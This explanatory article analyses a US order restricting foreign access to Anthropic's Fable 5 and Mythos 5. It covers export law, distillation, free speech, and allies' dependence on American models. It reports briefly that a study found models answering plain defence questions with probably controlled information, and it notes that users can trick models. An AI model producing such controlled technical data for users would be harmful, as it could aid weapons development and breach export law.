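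The order also did not put a lasting stop to distillation. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. If US agencies are right that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable's answers, the company still had time to collect the answers it wanted.

### Is using a model an export?

Export law mostly covers the transfer of items such as chips, blueprints and source code. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer without receiving the model itself.

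The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. The vote suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The Commerce Department could reply that giving users access to a model releases its technology, because they can distill it by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the department's rules, "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The deemed export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't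 make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make sharing a model's answers a controlled release either.

The department's legal grounds were a poor fit for the order. It cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The rule lets the department send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes an immediate licence requirement. Such letters usually concern particular customers, such as a Chinese chipmaker, but this one covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls unprecedented.

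Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation process the law requires, and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued. It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)), so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

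Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things that the government might try to control.

| What the government restricts | Whom it affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who receives the file, including a developer's foreign staff | Users of a hosted model never receive it |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Use of online software has not traditionally counted as an export |
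| Particular answers | Users who ask for controlled information | The developer has to recognise such answers as the model writes them |

Controlling weights has the firmest legal basis, but Rozenshtein warns that it might lock out some of the companies' researchers who are needed to fix a model's safeguards, and might make it harder to recruit foreign talent.

### Why a service is hard to police

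An exporter of AI chips has relatively few customers, and each order involves a contract, an address and a delivery that officials can check. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The model's answers cross borders like any other internet traffic, and someone can copy a file of weights without a physical shipment for officials to inspect.

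Nationality is even harder to check than location. The order treated anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. An internet address can't show that a user in Ohio is a foreign student or that a user in Paris is an American tourist. A developer could demand passports, but it would have to verify and store them for a huge number of people, and a spy could use somebody else's.

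An approved list is more practical. The 26 June letter allowed named organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 without a licence, so Anthropic didn't have to sort individuals by nationality. That works for a specialised tool with a few dozen or a few hundred institutional customers, but it wouldn't for a public chatbot.

### When the answer itself is controlled

American law already restricts the export of some information, such as technical data on missile guidance. In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, researchers from the Law Reform Institute argue that these restrictions apply whether an engineer or an AI model wrote the information. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of defence equipment, without trying to trick them. Every model produced information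 that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The researchers didn't build anything from the answers, so some of the information may have been wrong.

If such an answer goes to a foreigner, the developer is probably the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to add. It could face civil penalties even if the user tricked the model.

Export law exempts public information, which includes much of what a model learns from the internet. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and giving them to one user in a private reply doesn't publish them.

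To comply fully, a developer would have to work out whether each answer contained controlled information and who was asking for it. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be illegal to give to a Russian in Russia. An expert can spend hours just classifying the information. Refusing to discuss any subject near a controlled one would make the model much less useful to engineers and students. Chinese developers also don't have to follow American export rules.

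Just Security therefore recommends that regulators focus on the most sensitive subjects, accept that filters will sometimes fail, and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. This looks like a better use of export law than a ban on foreign users, because it targets dangerous information directly. But it would do little against distillation, because someone copying a model can learn a great deal from its ordinary answers about programming, which would not need a licence.

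### Published code and free speech

The encryption controls of the 1990s failed partly because the knowledge spread, but they also faced legal challenges under the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and treated his source code as speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. A different appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

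Export rules now exempt published software, an exception that Harvard Law Review links to free-speech values. The exemption helps open-weight models most, because the developer of a closed model publishes neither the weights nor the code. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has barred the president from restricting through economic sanctions. But Lutnick's letter relied on export law, which has no such limit.

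It is also unclear whether weights count as speech. Programmers read source code to learn from one another, but nobody can read trillions of numbers that way. Courts may take a long time to decide, because challenges to export licensing often end before a ruling on the main question. When the law firm Stagg P.C. sued the State Department, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) dismissed its speech claim because the licensing rules didn't cover what the firm wanted to say. In 2021, the government argued that a case over files for 3D-printed guns was moot because the State Department no longer controlled the files' export (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023)).

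### The advantage of an off switch

Controlling a hosted model has one great advantage over controlling chips, which is that the provider can withdraw access after granting it. Once Nvidia has shipped a chip, the United States can't take it back or switch it off. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours and could restore them just as easily. DeepSeek kept using chips it had bought before the rules tightened, but users of a hosted model can stockpile only the answers it has already given.

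Chatham House recommends restricting access to running models as one of several layers. But it is hard to restrict one group of users without affecting others, so this measure is more useful in an emergency than as a permanent barrier against a state that can open accounts under false names.

Even in an emergency, the government could use something less drastic than a global shutdown. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks a standard process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies for them. Anthropic's eventual fix is an example of a proportionate remedy. When the new filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Fable 5 stays available for everything else.

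A secret letter to a single company also invites suspicion. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the digital rights group EFF says the administration has repeatedly singled the company out. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The government may not need export law to restrict a launch. On 26 June another developer, apparently OpenAI, said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. A request can be quicker than a rule and avoids the argument about what counts as an export, but it makes it even harder for everyone else to predict when they might lose access.

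### What allies learned

The British AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. Businesses that had built it into their work were interrupted in the middle of tasks, and they usually had no claim under their contracts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also set back allies' cyber capabilities.

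Woodward and Rogoyski think this dependence matters most in cyber defence, where defenders increasingly use the best models to find flaws and investigate break-ins. If the United States withdrew those models from its allies, attackers could still use open-weight models or disguised accounts. An ally could then face attackers using nearly the best AI, without having the best models for its own defence.

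Export controls on AI models have been compared to American control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Few allies could do the same with AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

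Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keeping an open-weight model in reserve on domestic computers. The reserve model needs hardware to run on; for Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, well above the minimum of 24 in the earlier estimate.

The most capable backup model would probably be Chinese, so an order meant to keep American AI away from China also gives allies a reason to use Chinese AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries may do so. Developers outside China also see a market for alternatives to American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

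The damage in June was limited. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most break-ins still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software, and that much defensive work doesn't need the best model. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and his view is supported by the fact that Americans lost the models too. But a government planning for a crisis has to consider what Washington can do as well as what it intended this time. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

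Woodward and Rogoyski want the United States to publish its criteria, consult allies before it acts, and keep models available to allied security agencies and operators of vital infrastructure even when the public loses access. The approved list for Mythos 5 shows such an exemption is practical, but the first organisations to regain access were American. Allies may never fully trust a promise of access, as Galileo suggests, but they would have less reason to look for alternatives if their defenders were on the list before the next order.
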